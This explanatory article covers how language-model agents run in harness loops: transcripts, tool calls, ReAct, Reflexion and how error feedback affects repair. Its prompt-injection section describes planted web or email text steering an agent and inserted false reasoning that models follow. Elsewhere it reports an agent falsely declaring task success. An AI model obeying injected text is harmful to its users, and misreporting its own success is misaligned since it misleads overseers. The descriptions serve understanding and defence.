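# How language models work in loops of prompts, tool calls and feedback

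## How a model's output becomes part of its next prompt

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. The input for one call, including any instructions and history, is called the prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, and each call starts from the same fixed weights, the numbers set during training. People can still hold long conversations with language models, and companies can use them to search the web or work on software for hours, because an ordinary program around the model runs a loop. It copies each reply into the next prompt, adds any results of that reply, and calls the model again.

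Engineers call the program around the model the harness. It builds the prompts, runs any tools (a web search, say, or a command on a computer) and controls when the loop stops. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop with tools and chooses its next action based on the results. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula Agent = Loop(LLM + Harness), where LLM stands for the language model. Usage varies, though, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding tool Codex by one of its engineers, uses "agent" for the harness itself.

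### Sending everything again

The harness resends the transcript, which is the growing record of messages, tool calls and results, with every call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer must send the whole conversation in each request. Some services store the history on their own servers so that the developer does not have to resend it. The model still has to process that history, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* warns that developers still pay for every earlier input token (a token is a word or part of one).

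The conversation history in a prompt may therefore be false. Anthropic lets developers write earlier replies themselves and present them as the model's. The model has nothing to check these replies against, because the transcript is its only record of earlier turns.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, writes the loop as a one-line update rule:

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (a(t), o(t))

Here t numbers the turns. In each turn, the harness calls the model once and returns something to it. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the model's final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.) The context C(t) is the full prompt at turn t, which contains the standing instructions, the goal and the transcript so far. The action a(t) is the model's reply, usually a tool call, and the observation o(t) is what the tool returns. The circled plus means that the harness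 appends the action and the observation, as a pair, to the end of the old prompt. Gumaan notes that almost every agent framework copies both word for word.

Applying the rule n times to a starting prompt C(0) gives C(0) followed by n pairs, with nothing dropped. If C(0) is c tokens long and each turn adds k tokens, the call at turn t (counting from 0) contains c + kt tokens, and the first n calls contain nc + kn(n−1)/2 in total. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, the hundredth call contains 101,000 tokens, and all hundred calls contain 5.15 million in total.

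Bolin confirms the quadratic growth for Codex, but explains that the work of running the model grows only linearly when the server reuses earlier computation. It can do this because each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Any change near the top of the prompt prevents this reuse, as happened when an early bug made Codex list its tools in an inconsistent order. To avoid this, when the working directory changes partway through, Codex appends a new message and leaves the outdated one in place.

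The prompt cannot grow forever, because it and the model's output must fit within the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a context window of 131,072 tokens for both models, which the imaginary agent above would fill in about 129 turns. A harness can make room by replacing older parts of the transcript with a summary, which engineers call compaction. This can lose important information, as happened when a summary replaced an email agent's history and left out an instruction.

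### One question, two calls

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an example in which a developer gives the model one tool, `get_weather`, which takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, answering takes two calls to the model.

| Call | Text the model receives | Text the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The definition of `get_weather`, then the question "what's the weather in Paris?" | A call to `get_weather` with Paris as the location |
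| 2 | The same definition and question, then the model's own tool call, then the result `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}` | "The weather in Paris today is 25C." |

Between the two calls, the developer's program looks up the temperature. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call is only a request, written as text in an agreed structure, that the harness may or may not carry out. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it contains the tool's name, the tool's input, and an identifier that later matches the result to the call. In the update rule, C(0) is the definition and the question, a(0) is the tool call, and o(0) is the temperature record. The second reply contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

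The table simplifies what the model receives, which is one continuous string with markers in it. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card shows such a string for a question about the weather in San Francisco. It opens with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and the level of reasoning effort. A developer message then asks for a friendly tone and defines the weather function, including an optional choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The user's question comes next, and the string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there with a line of reasoning, "Need to use function get_weather", and then a message addressed to the function with San Francisco as the location. Another marker closes the call.

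The developer message in this example defines `get_current_weather`, but the reply calls `get_weather`, a mistake that a working harness would catch. The harness that Mavrin (2026) built for these models in *In harmony with gpt-oss* treats a call to an unknown tool as an error from which the model can probably recover, and retries up to ten times.

The model card does not show the second prompt. In the documentation for vllm-mlx, which is third-party software for running the models, *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render* shows that the result enters as a message from the function, addressed to the assistant. The second prompt therefore consists of the first prompt, the model's reasoning and function call, the message containing the temperature, and another marker that opens the assistant's turn.

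System, developer, user, assistant and tool are message roles, labels that mark where each piece of text is supposed to come from and how much authority it has. OpenAI trains gpt-oss to resolve conflicts between instructions in that order, with system messages ranking highest. A web page returned by a search tool ranks lowest, so if an instruction hidden in the page conflicts with the user's, the model should follow the user's. It may still follow the hidden one, because it learned the ranking in training and nothing in the prompt's text enforces it.

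### Where the returned text comes from

Text can come back into the prompt from the model itself, from a tool or other program, or from a person, and its source affects what the next call can achieve. A draft or reasoning that returns unaltered adds no facts from outside the model, though later steps can still build on it. A tool's result adds outside information, such as today's temperature in Paris, which the model could not have learned in training. Engineers call such information external feedback when it bears on whether an answer is right.

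A user can tell the model what they wanted, which no tool can do. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model reads the file with a shell command and eventually reports that it has added the diagram, but the user replies that it "is missing the bike shed". The harness appends the report and the complaint to everything before them, and the loop starts again.

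Role labels don't reliably identify who wrote the text in a prompt. Codex describes the working directory to the model in a message with the user's role, although the harness wrote it. Anthropic's interface carries tool results inside user messages. *The Agentic Loop* (Ross, 2026) sketches a program that waits for a person's approval before it sends an email. If the person refuses, the refusal and any instructions they add go back to the model as a tool result. Anyone trying to work out why a loop went wrong therefore has to trace the text to its author instead of relying on the label.

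### Fixed chains and agent loops

Language models took their own output as input before they used tools. This happens even within a single call, because a model writes its reply one token at a time and each new token depends on the ones before it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from 2022, uses this by leading the model to write out intermediate steps that its answer can then draw on. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, counts it as the first step away from one-shot prompting and notes that it helps on problems a single pass handles poorly.

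Least-to-most prompting, from the same year, spreads the steps over several calls. The model first breaks a hard problem into easier ones, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next problem. For example, the question might be how long a 300-page book will last someone who reads 20 pages a day, five days a week. In one call, the model works out that the person reads 100 pages a week. The next prompt contains the original question and this answer, so the model only has to divide 300 by 100.

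Here a program still decides that the sub-answers come in list order. Macedo, reporting guidance from Anthropic, distinguishes a workflow, in which a developer fixes the sequence in advance, from an agent, in which the model chooses the next step. The companies' sample code shows the same difference. One sample in OpenAI's guide, which fetches a horoscope, calls the model, runs the tool, calls the model again and prints the reply. If the second reply contained another tool call, the program would not run it. Anthropic instead gives a loop that runs the tool and calls the model again for as long as the model's reply contains a tool call. The developer no longer knows in advance how many calls there will be or which tools they will use. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, set the usual pattern for such loops.

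The open form of the loop is less predictable, and not every task needs it. For the longer-running loops that people now set up around coding agents, Macedo suggests using a loop only when the result of one turn changes the next action. Otherwise, a scheduled prompt is enough.

### From examples in the prompt to training

Early prompts of this kind contained a few solved problems or sample tool calls, which the model imitated. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an intermediate stage. The developer defined the tools in the text of the prompt, and the model wrote its call between tags. The developer had to make generation stop at the closing tag so that the real result could be inserted next.

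Developers now train models to work in these loops. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, a Python environment and any functions a developer defines. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories (whole runs of actions and results) that use Anthropic's standard tools for jobs such as running commands and editing files. It advises developers to use those tools over custom equivalents because Claude calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better.

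Mavrin shows that such training affects a model even when its prompt defines no tools. He gave gpt-oss-20b 651 snippets of reasoning from agent logs, without defining any tools. In a small share of cases the model called tools anyway, and the same few names recurred. 4.8% of the time it called a tool for running commands, using the name it had evidently learned in training. In public logs the larger gpt-oss-120b had called an undefined file-editing tool, `apply_patch`, 860 times. The failure disappeared once Mavrin supplied the tool, which suggests that the model was not simply hallucinating.

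Mavrin then built a harness with the tools the model expected and its native message format. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that OpenAI had published. With a generic harness, the larger model scored 26% on the public leaderboard, against a published 62.4%. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so his scores don't show how much each contributed. At the highest reasoning setting, he also reran attempts that overflowed the context window. Even so, the results make it hard to treat an agent's score as a measure of the model alone.

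### Four questions to ask of any loop

The text that comes back to the model may be a temperature, an error message, a score, another model's reply or the model's own last draft. It determines what the model has to work with on the next call.

A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether an output is correct. The weather example has no verifier, so the user takes the figure that the harness passes along on trust. Macedo sorted fifty loops from a public catalogue by their main check. Half relied on a deterministic check, such as a program's exit code, and another fifth on a fixed rule. A model acted as judge in 22%, and one loop depended mainly on a person. Macedo read the catalogue entries but did not run the loops, so these figures describe what the designers intended.

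The update rule keeps everything from earlier turns, but real harnesses often keep less. OpenAI tells developers to remove gpt-oss's reasoning from past assistant turns, whereas Anthropic requires them to send Claude's reasoning back unchanged while tool use is under way. Macedo describes a design at the far extreme, which programmers call the Ralph loop. It replays the same prompt with an empty history every time and stores all progress in files.

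In the simplest case, the loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. The harness may also stop the loop at a step limit or when the context window is full, and the model may refuse to continue. When Anthropic runs the tools on its own servers and the loop reaches its cap, the reply comes back with a "pause" status, meaning the work is unfinished. Macedo wants every loop's possible endings to be specified in advance, so that running out of budget is never mistaken for success.

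## ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls

In chain-of-thought prompting, every fact in the model's reasoning comes from its training. By 2022, researchers could also have a model issue commands, such as web searches, without writing any reasoning in between. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two approaches. The model writes a thought and then an action, receives an observation, and repeats the cycle until it gives an answer.

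A thought is free text that the harness does not act on. The paper starts with the set A of actions that the environment accepts and enlarges it to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from A returns an observation, but a thought from L only adds text to the context. A thought can state something that the transcript only implies, such as which part of a question is still unanswered, and the model can use that when it writes the next action.

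### One question in five steps

For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a few complete runs that they had written by hand for it to imitate. They did not train the model. They wrote six runs for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on at least two Wikipedia passages. The model had three actions. `Search` returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or up to five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. `Lookup` returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and `Finish` submits an answer. They made retrieval weaker than a real search engine's so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page.

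One of the six handwritten runs is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question is what the elevation range is for the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought, in short | Action | Observation, in short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the orogeny, find the area, then find the area's elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
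| 2 | This does not mention the eastern sector, so look it up | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The area is the High Plains, so find their elevation | `Search[High Plains]` | The name refers to one of two regions |
| 4 | Search for the one in the United States | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That range is the answer | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

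In the first thought, the model turns the question into a plan and chooses the first search term. In the second, it compares the result with the plan and identifies the missing piece, which becomes the phrase to look up. In the third, it combines a fact from the observation (the High Plains) with the remaining step of the plan (the elevation) to form the next search. In the fourth, it corrects a search that led to an ambiguous title. In the last, it picks the figure out of a longer passage, and the `Finish` action then ends the loop without any check of the answer.

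For comparison, the researchers made an acting-only prompt by deleting the thoughts from these handwritten runs, leaving the searches unchanged. They made a reasoning-only prompt by deleting the actions and observations. Any difference in the scores should therefore come from what they removed.

### The 2022 scores

The researchers tested the method on three more tasks. In FEVER, the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. ALFWorld is a text game set in a household, with goals such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that meets every requirement in an instruction. The figures below are percentages of correct answers or completed tasks.

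| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | | |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | | |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Earlier systems trained on the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

PaLM is long out of date, so only the comparisons between rows are still of interest. ReAct beat acting alone on all four tasks. On HotpotQA, though, it scored slightly lower than both reasoning alone and answering directly. It did better on FEVER, where a small detail can make a claim false. One claim was that the film *Reign Over Me* dated from 2010. The reasoning-only model agreed, but ReAct found a page that gave the year as 2007 and rejected the claim.

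The gains were largest in ALFWorld. The 71% comes from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%, but ReAct's worst prompt still beat the best acting-only one. In one game, the acting-only agent picked up a knife, tried to clean it before going to the sink, and then kept repeating the same failing commands. The ReAct agent wrote down each next subgoal and finished the task. When the researchers restricted the thoughts to restating the goal and the current subgoal, the best score fell to 53%.

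### Why the answers were wrong

To understand the HotpotQA result, Yao and colleagues took 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each of the two methods and labelled all 200 by hand. The wrong answers had these causes:

| Cause | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning, including repeated steps | 47% | 16% |
| Search that returned nothing useful | 23% | |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
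| Correct answer that did not match the answer key | 29% | 28% |

The 0% is a share of ReAct's wrong answers only. Among its right answers, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone. For example, when asked which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time, ReAct found a page about a district of Venice and no page for About Time. It then stated that About Time was a 2013 film and picked San Marco, which was correct.

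Access to Wikipedia removed one cause of wrong answers, but the loop added others. An unhelpful search often disrupted the model's reasoning, and sometimes the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, which later agents also do. The sample is small, and the method's own designers labelled it. If it is representative, mismatches with the answer key lowered each method's HotpotQA score by about 20 points, ten times the gap between the two scores.

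Since reasoning alone was better at structuring an argument and ReAct at getting facts right, the researchers combined them. For the reasoning part, they sampled 21 chains per question and took the most common answer. This vote alone scored 33.4% on HotpotQA and 60.4% on FEVER. One combination started with ReAct and switched to the vote if ReAct had no answer after seven steps (five on FEVER). It got the best HotpotQA score, 35.1%. The other started with the vote and switched to ReAct if the most common answer had less than half the votes, a sign that the model might not know the answer. It got the best FEVER score, 64.6%. Both combinations needed only three to five chains to match the vote alone with 21.

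### Training replaces the examples

Smaller versions of PaLM could not learn the ReAct pattern from examples in their prompts, and ReAct scored worst of the four methods on HotpotQA with these models. After Yao and colleagues trained them on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct scored best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct outscored the 62-billion-parameter model using any of the prompting methods.

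Developers have since moved the pattern out of the prompt and into training. Macedo places ReAct beside Toolformer, a method that taught a model when to call outside programs, and describes ReAct's cycle as infrastructure that harnesses now provide by default. In *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, Prakash (2026) identifies the same basic loop in coding agents such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw.

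Models often learn first by imitating demonstrations and then by practising in live loops, where reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the Chinese company MiniMax's models, describes practice runs of up to 192,000 tokens. The reward combines success at the task with scores for speed and for the agent's behaviour along the way. MiniMax has used the training system with hundreds of harnesses, and this variety might prevent the dependence on particular tool names that Mavrin found in gpt-oss.

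*PRIOR* (2026) reports that removing intermediate reasoning steps from demonstrations of tool use made the resulting models less accurate after reinforcement learning, even when the total amount of reasoning before tool calls was comparable.

ReAct's three actions were specific to one experiment. Developers now often connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server lists its tools and the inputs they take, and the harness copies these definitions into the prompt and forwards the model's calls. Developers therefore don't have to write a new connection for every pairing of tool and harness, but a model may still use the tools badly. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes a test in which agents that operate a computer through its screen also received MCP tools. The tools raised the success rate of a reasoning model but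 lowered that of a non-reasoning one. The non-reasoning model never used the spreadsheet tools, and it wrongly declared success on 33% of the 309 tasks, compared with 22% for the reasoning model.

### Keeping the reasoning between calls

In ReAct, thoughts stay in the transcript. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows how this works with current Claude models, using the example of a user who asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. In one version, Claude reasons only once, at the start, and then calls a calculator and a database. In the other, it also reasons after each result. When the calculator returns 7,500, Claude writes that it should query the database next. When the database returns 5,200, Claude works out that 7,500 is 44% higher and then replies. Anthropic calls this interleaved thinking, and it is essentially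 ReAct's cycle with the thoughts in separate blocks that the harness has to send back.

Some harnesses don't send them back. In the MiniMax-M2 report, the update rule also includes the reasoning, r(t):

C(t+1) = C(t) ⊕ (r(t), a(t), o(t))

Without r(t), the model can see what it did but has to work out why again. MiniMax (2025) complained that many applications were running M2 this way, partly because a widely used OpenAI interface could not pass the reasoning back to the model. In MiniMax's own tests, dropping the reasoning cut M2's score from 87 to 64 on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves customers under a company's rules, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. On the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the score fell only from 69.4 to 67.2.

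Other teams found smaller benefits from keeping earlier reasoning. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports a loss of 3 to 5 points on τ²-Bench when the harness removes all of it. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping it helps reasoning models by roughly 2–5% on a test of tool calls over several turns. M2's much larger drop may have occurred because it learned during training to rely on its earlier reasoning.

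### When a new thought is worth writing

The model may not need a new thought before every action, even if old thoughts are worth keeping. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and deleted all the reasoning after a chosen turn. They left the actions and observations in place and had the model generate each later action four times. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others were enough for several turns.

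The researchers then went through successful runs from the second turn on, deleting one thought at a time. They kept a deletion only if the original actions at that turn and every later one remained almost as probable. After training on these shortened runs and then by reinforcement learning, the model succeeded about as often as one trained in the standard way. It used 80% fewer reasoning tokens on WebShop and 32% fewer on ScienceWorld, a text-based science task. In 2022, Yao and colleagues had similarly chosen by hand where to include thoughts. They put a thought before every action in their question-answering examples, but included thoughts only occasionally in their ALFWorld and WebShop examples.

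Long reasoning can make results worse, at least in small models. Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 tasks that required choosing and filling in a function call. It got 44% right with no reasoning and 64% with 32 tokens of reasoning, but only 25% with 256 tokens. *ToolSearcher* (2026) reports mixed results from adding a thought before each search for a suitable tool, since the thoughts often just paraphrased the request. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also describes cases where reasoning made the outcome worse. In one, the model got a calculation wrong by doing it in its reasoning instead of running code. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it.

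On balance, written thoughts still help when they connect new evidence to the next action, but requiring one thought for every action now looks wasteful.

### Current models over many turns

Cheng and colleagues also ran larger models in a ReAct-style loop. GPT-5.5 completed 91% of tasks in AppWorld, which involves using everyday applications, but only 46% in a test of finding obscure information. On WebShop it succeeded 40% of the time, about the same as PaLM in 2022, although the two set-ups may differ. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 53% on WebShop. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 16% to the same score after training, so practice on the task seems to matter as much as general ability on WebShop. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

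Models also have trouble following many rules at once. In *CCTU*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 200 tool-use tasks with an average of seven types of constraint each, such as a cap on tool calls or a required order. No model completed more than 20% of the tasks when it had to respect every constraint. A program checked each step and explained any violation in detail, but the models often failed to correct themselves.

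An agent that writes a plan may not follow it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that ReAct agents abandoned their stated plans more than half the time in the investigations it analyses, even with Claude Opus 4.5. Some lost track of earlier steps as the transcript grew, and others settled on a cause too early and skipped the remaining checks.

### Text that steers the agent

ReAct puts everything, including the user's question and text retrieved from Wikipedia, into one stream of text. Even with today's message roles, a model may mistake retrieved text for an instruction. Anyone who can write text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

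The loop makes the problem worse because the planted text stays in the transcript. If the model adopts the planted aim in a thought, that thought appears in later prompts as the model's own reasoning. Because the model has tools, it may then send a message or delete a file, whereas a model without tools could only give a bad answer.

Changing an agent's thoughts can greatly change its behaviour. Yao and colleagues rescued a failing ALFWorld run by editing two of them. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested whether bad reasoning could mislead a model, using 400 choices between two ALFWorld actions. In each, a plausible but wrong argument for one action was inserted as the model's own reasoning. The original model followed it 82% of the time, and a version with extra training in judging actions followed it 28% of the time. A misleading argument on a web page would probably succeed less often,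 because it wouldn't be presented as the model's own reasoning.

Limits in the harness are a firmer defence than trained respect for message roles, because they don't depend on how the model interprets a message. Yao and colleagues limited their agent to Wikipedia and a simulated shop, where it couldn't edit articles or buy anything real. A program can also reject forbidden calls. The checker that Ye and colleagues built for their test can block access to certain data until the agent is authorized, and a harness could use a similar rule for security. The approval step that Ross sketched for emails is another such limit.

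Developers can also split the work between two models. One reads the untrusted page and may return only a value in a fixed form, such as a price or a date. The other has the tools but never receives the page. This works well for looking up a price, but less well for an assistant that replies to strangers' emails, because the assistant needs both the untrusted text and the ability to send messages.

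## Error messages that help an agent repair its work or make it repeat a mistake

The error message from a failed tool call is external feedback that can improve the model's next attempt. Whether it does depends largely on what the message contains and what else the harness leaves in the prompt.

### Writing down a lesson

In *Reflexion*, an early method from Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), a ReAct agent attempted a task, and a program or another model judged whether the agent had failed. After a failure, the agent read the transcript and the verdict and wrote a short lesson about what went wrong. The harness then reset the task and started again with the lesson in the prompt, keeping at most the last three lessons.

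In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, but then went to desk 2 and tried twice to use the lamp there, and nothing happened. In its lesson, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. On its second attempt at the game, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

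Over 12 attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 such games. An agent that started over without writing lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts. Lessons did not help on every task. Shinn and colleagues stopped the WebShop test after four attempts because the agent was not improving, and a weaker model scored 26% on programming problems with or without the method.

The lessons also depended on a way to check the code. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% when it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures. It solved 60% with the tests but no reflection, and 52% with reflection but no tests, because without test results it couldn't identify correct code and kept changing it.

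### One rejected command, four kinds of feedback

Reflexion leaves the model to work out what to change. The program that rejected the attempt often has useful information that its error message omits. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built a harness called VeriHarness to measure how much that information helps.

The experiment used 50 text adventures generated with the program TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a goal that took two steps. The model had to write a plan of up to four commands, which the harness ran from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the harness returned it with feedback and prompted the model for a new one, with a limit of four calls in total. Two open models played every game with each of four kinds of feedback.

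In one game, the model's plan was `go east`, `open chest`, `take spork`. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. The harness numbers commands from zero, so the raw feedback was "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." The message doesn't indicate whether the chest has another name, is locked or is in a different room.

The most detailed feedback gave the location of the error (`commands[1]`), the observed value (`open chest`) and 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point. The list included `close type 4 chest` and `take spork from type 4 chest`. The model's next plan was `go east`, `examine type 4 chest` and `take spork from type 4 chest`, which won the game.

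| Feedback after a rejected plan | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and observed value | 18 | 9 |
| Location, observed value and alternatives, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, as JSON with named fields | 36 | 29 |

The success rate rose by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56) from the first row to the last. Each model succeeded about equally often in both rows on the first call, before any feedback, so nearly all of the difference came from the retries. Most of the gain came from the alternatives, which added 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama when the rest of the JSON stayed the same. Showing where the error was helped very little without the alternatives.

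Using JSON, a format for structured data, instead of prose did not meaningfully increase the number of games won. It somewhat reduced the number of calls, from 147 to 130 for Qwen.

Extra attempts did not make up for poor feedback. Ray and Goyal raised the cap from four calls to eight on 15 of the games. With the original error message, Qwen still won four games and Llama two. With the alternative messages, Qwen's wins rose from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

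These games suit the method unusually well because a list of 12 commands in a two-step game often nearly gives away the answer, as it did with the spork. But a compiler can rarely list the valid replacements for a faulty line. The result should apply best to mistakes where the options are few and known, such as a misspelled tool name or a missing file.

Feedback also can't help with an error the check misses. In a small programming test, Qwen's first answers passed the one visible test on all 15 problems, so the harness never prompted the model for a repair, even though one answer failed the hidden tests.

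### How a failed call makes itself more likely

Every retry in the TextWorld games included the rejected plan. Leaving a failed action in the prompt can lead a model to repeat it, because language models tend to continue patterns they find there. Components called induction heads match the current text to an earlier occurrence and copy what followed. After a failure, the goal and tools are unchanged, and the prompt now contains the failed call, which the model may copy.

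Gumaan measured this in six small models, using a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test started from a correct call and broke it in a fixed way, for example by writing `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')` where the argument should be `name`. All the models therefore faced the same kinds of mistake. Using the notation of the update rule, the "corrective gain" of recording a failed call a and its error message o is

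G = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C ⊕ (a, o))

where p is the probability that the model writes that exact call. If the record helps, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models. On average, the odds of each token in the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." The presence of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase. In a second test, with faulty Python programs, real error messages did push the models slightly away from the failed code, but the models' tendency to copy that code was much stronger.

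The table shows the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often the model would have repeated the failed call exactly if it always chose the most probable next token. Before the failure, that figure was 0% for every model.

| Model | Share before failure | Share after failure | Exact repeat after failure |
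|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 48% | 27% |
| Average | 6% | 54% | 19% |

Within the SmolLM2 family, larger models repeated themselves less and copied less, but they did not make better use of the error. Size isn't the only factor, since the largest model did worse than two smaller ones from other families. Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. Extending a line through the results gives about 38 billion as the size at which the effect would vanish, but leaving out a single model moves that estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan does not treat it as a prediction.

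Rewording the error message made no measurable difference, even when the longer version named the right argument. Quoting the failed call in the message, as Python often does, made the agent slightly more likely to repeat the call, and a second failure of the same call made a repeat much more likely.

This may help explain why alternatives worked so well in TextWorld. They put complete, correct commands into the prompt, so a model could copy one of those instead. The models tested there were also much larger.

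### Removing the call or starting again

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each, and compared several remedies. One replaced the failed call with a short description of the error. Another left the transcript unchanged but blocked the model from completing any call that had already failed. A third, a clean restart, deleted the failed step.

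| What the harness does after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also instructs the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
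| Uses a description and blocks repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

The clean restart caused the most repetition. It gave the model the same prompt that had led to the failure, and because the model always chose the most probable token, it made the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect. Gumaan concludes that the prompt has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call. Reflexion's restarts in ALFWorld fit this principle, since the new prompt contains a lesson instead of the failed attempt.

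Reducing repetition did not increase the number of solved tasks. In one task, the model converted 88 km to miles and then made the same faulty `write_file` call five times. When the harness blocked the repeat, the model kept the faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. Only the instruction not to repeat raised the number of solved tasks, from 10 to 14. It had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why it helped.

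### Loops that do not end

Much larger models repeat themselves too, although the evidence doesn't show whether copying is the cause. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that on two question-answering tasks, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of cases when it planned one step at a time, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned all the steps in advance. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent trying to open a mechanical lockbox kept trying the same series of joints. A failed move left the box unchanged, so the next observation gave the model no new reason to try something else.

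An agent can keep repeating a tool call even when the call succeeds. Catovic (2026), in *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*, describes how the company Funnel randomly assigned its data agent's tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM ran the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one case, the tool returned only a 20-row preview, and the model kept running the query to get the rest. GLM took less than half as long as Opus per model call, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task to Opus's 11 and took 14% longer overall. Catovic puts much of the blame on the harness, which had no safeguard against repeated calls and did not make clear what a successful response contained.

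Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to the transcript, without an effective limit. The program flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| What lacked a limit | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
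| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
| Agents that restart, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 |

The LiteRAG project and an NVIDIA assistant both keep prompting a model until it gives a suitable reply, and if it never does, they never stop. LiteRAG requests a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. The NVIDIA assistant responds to an empty reply by adding "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and trying again, so each attempt makes the prompt longer.

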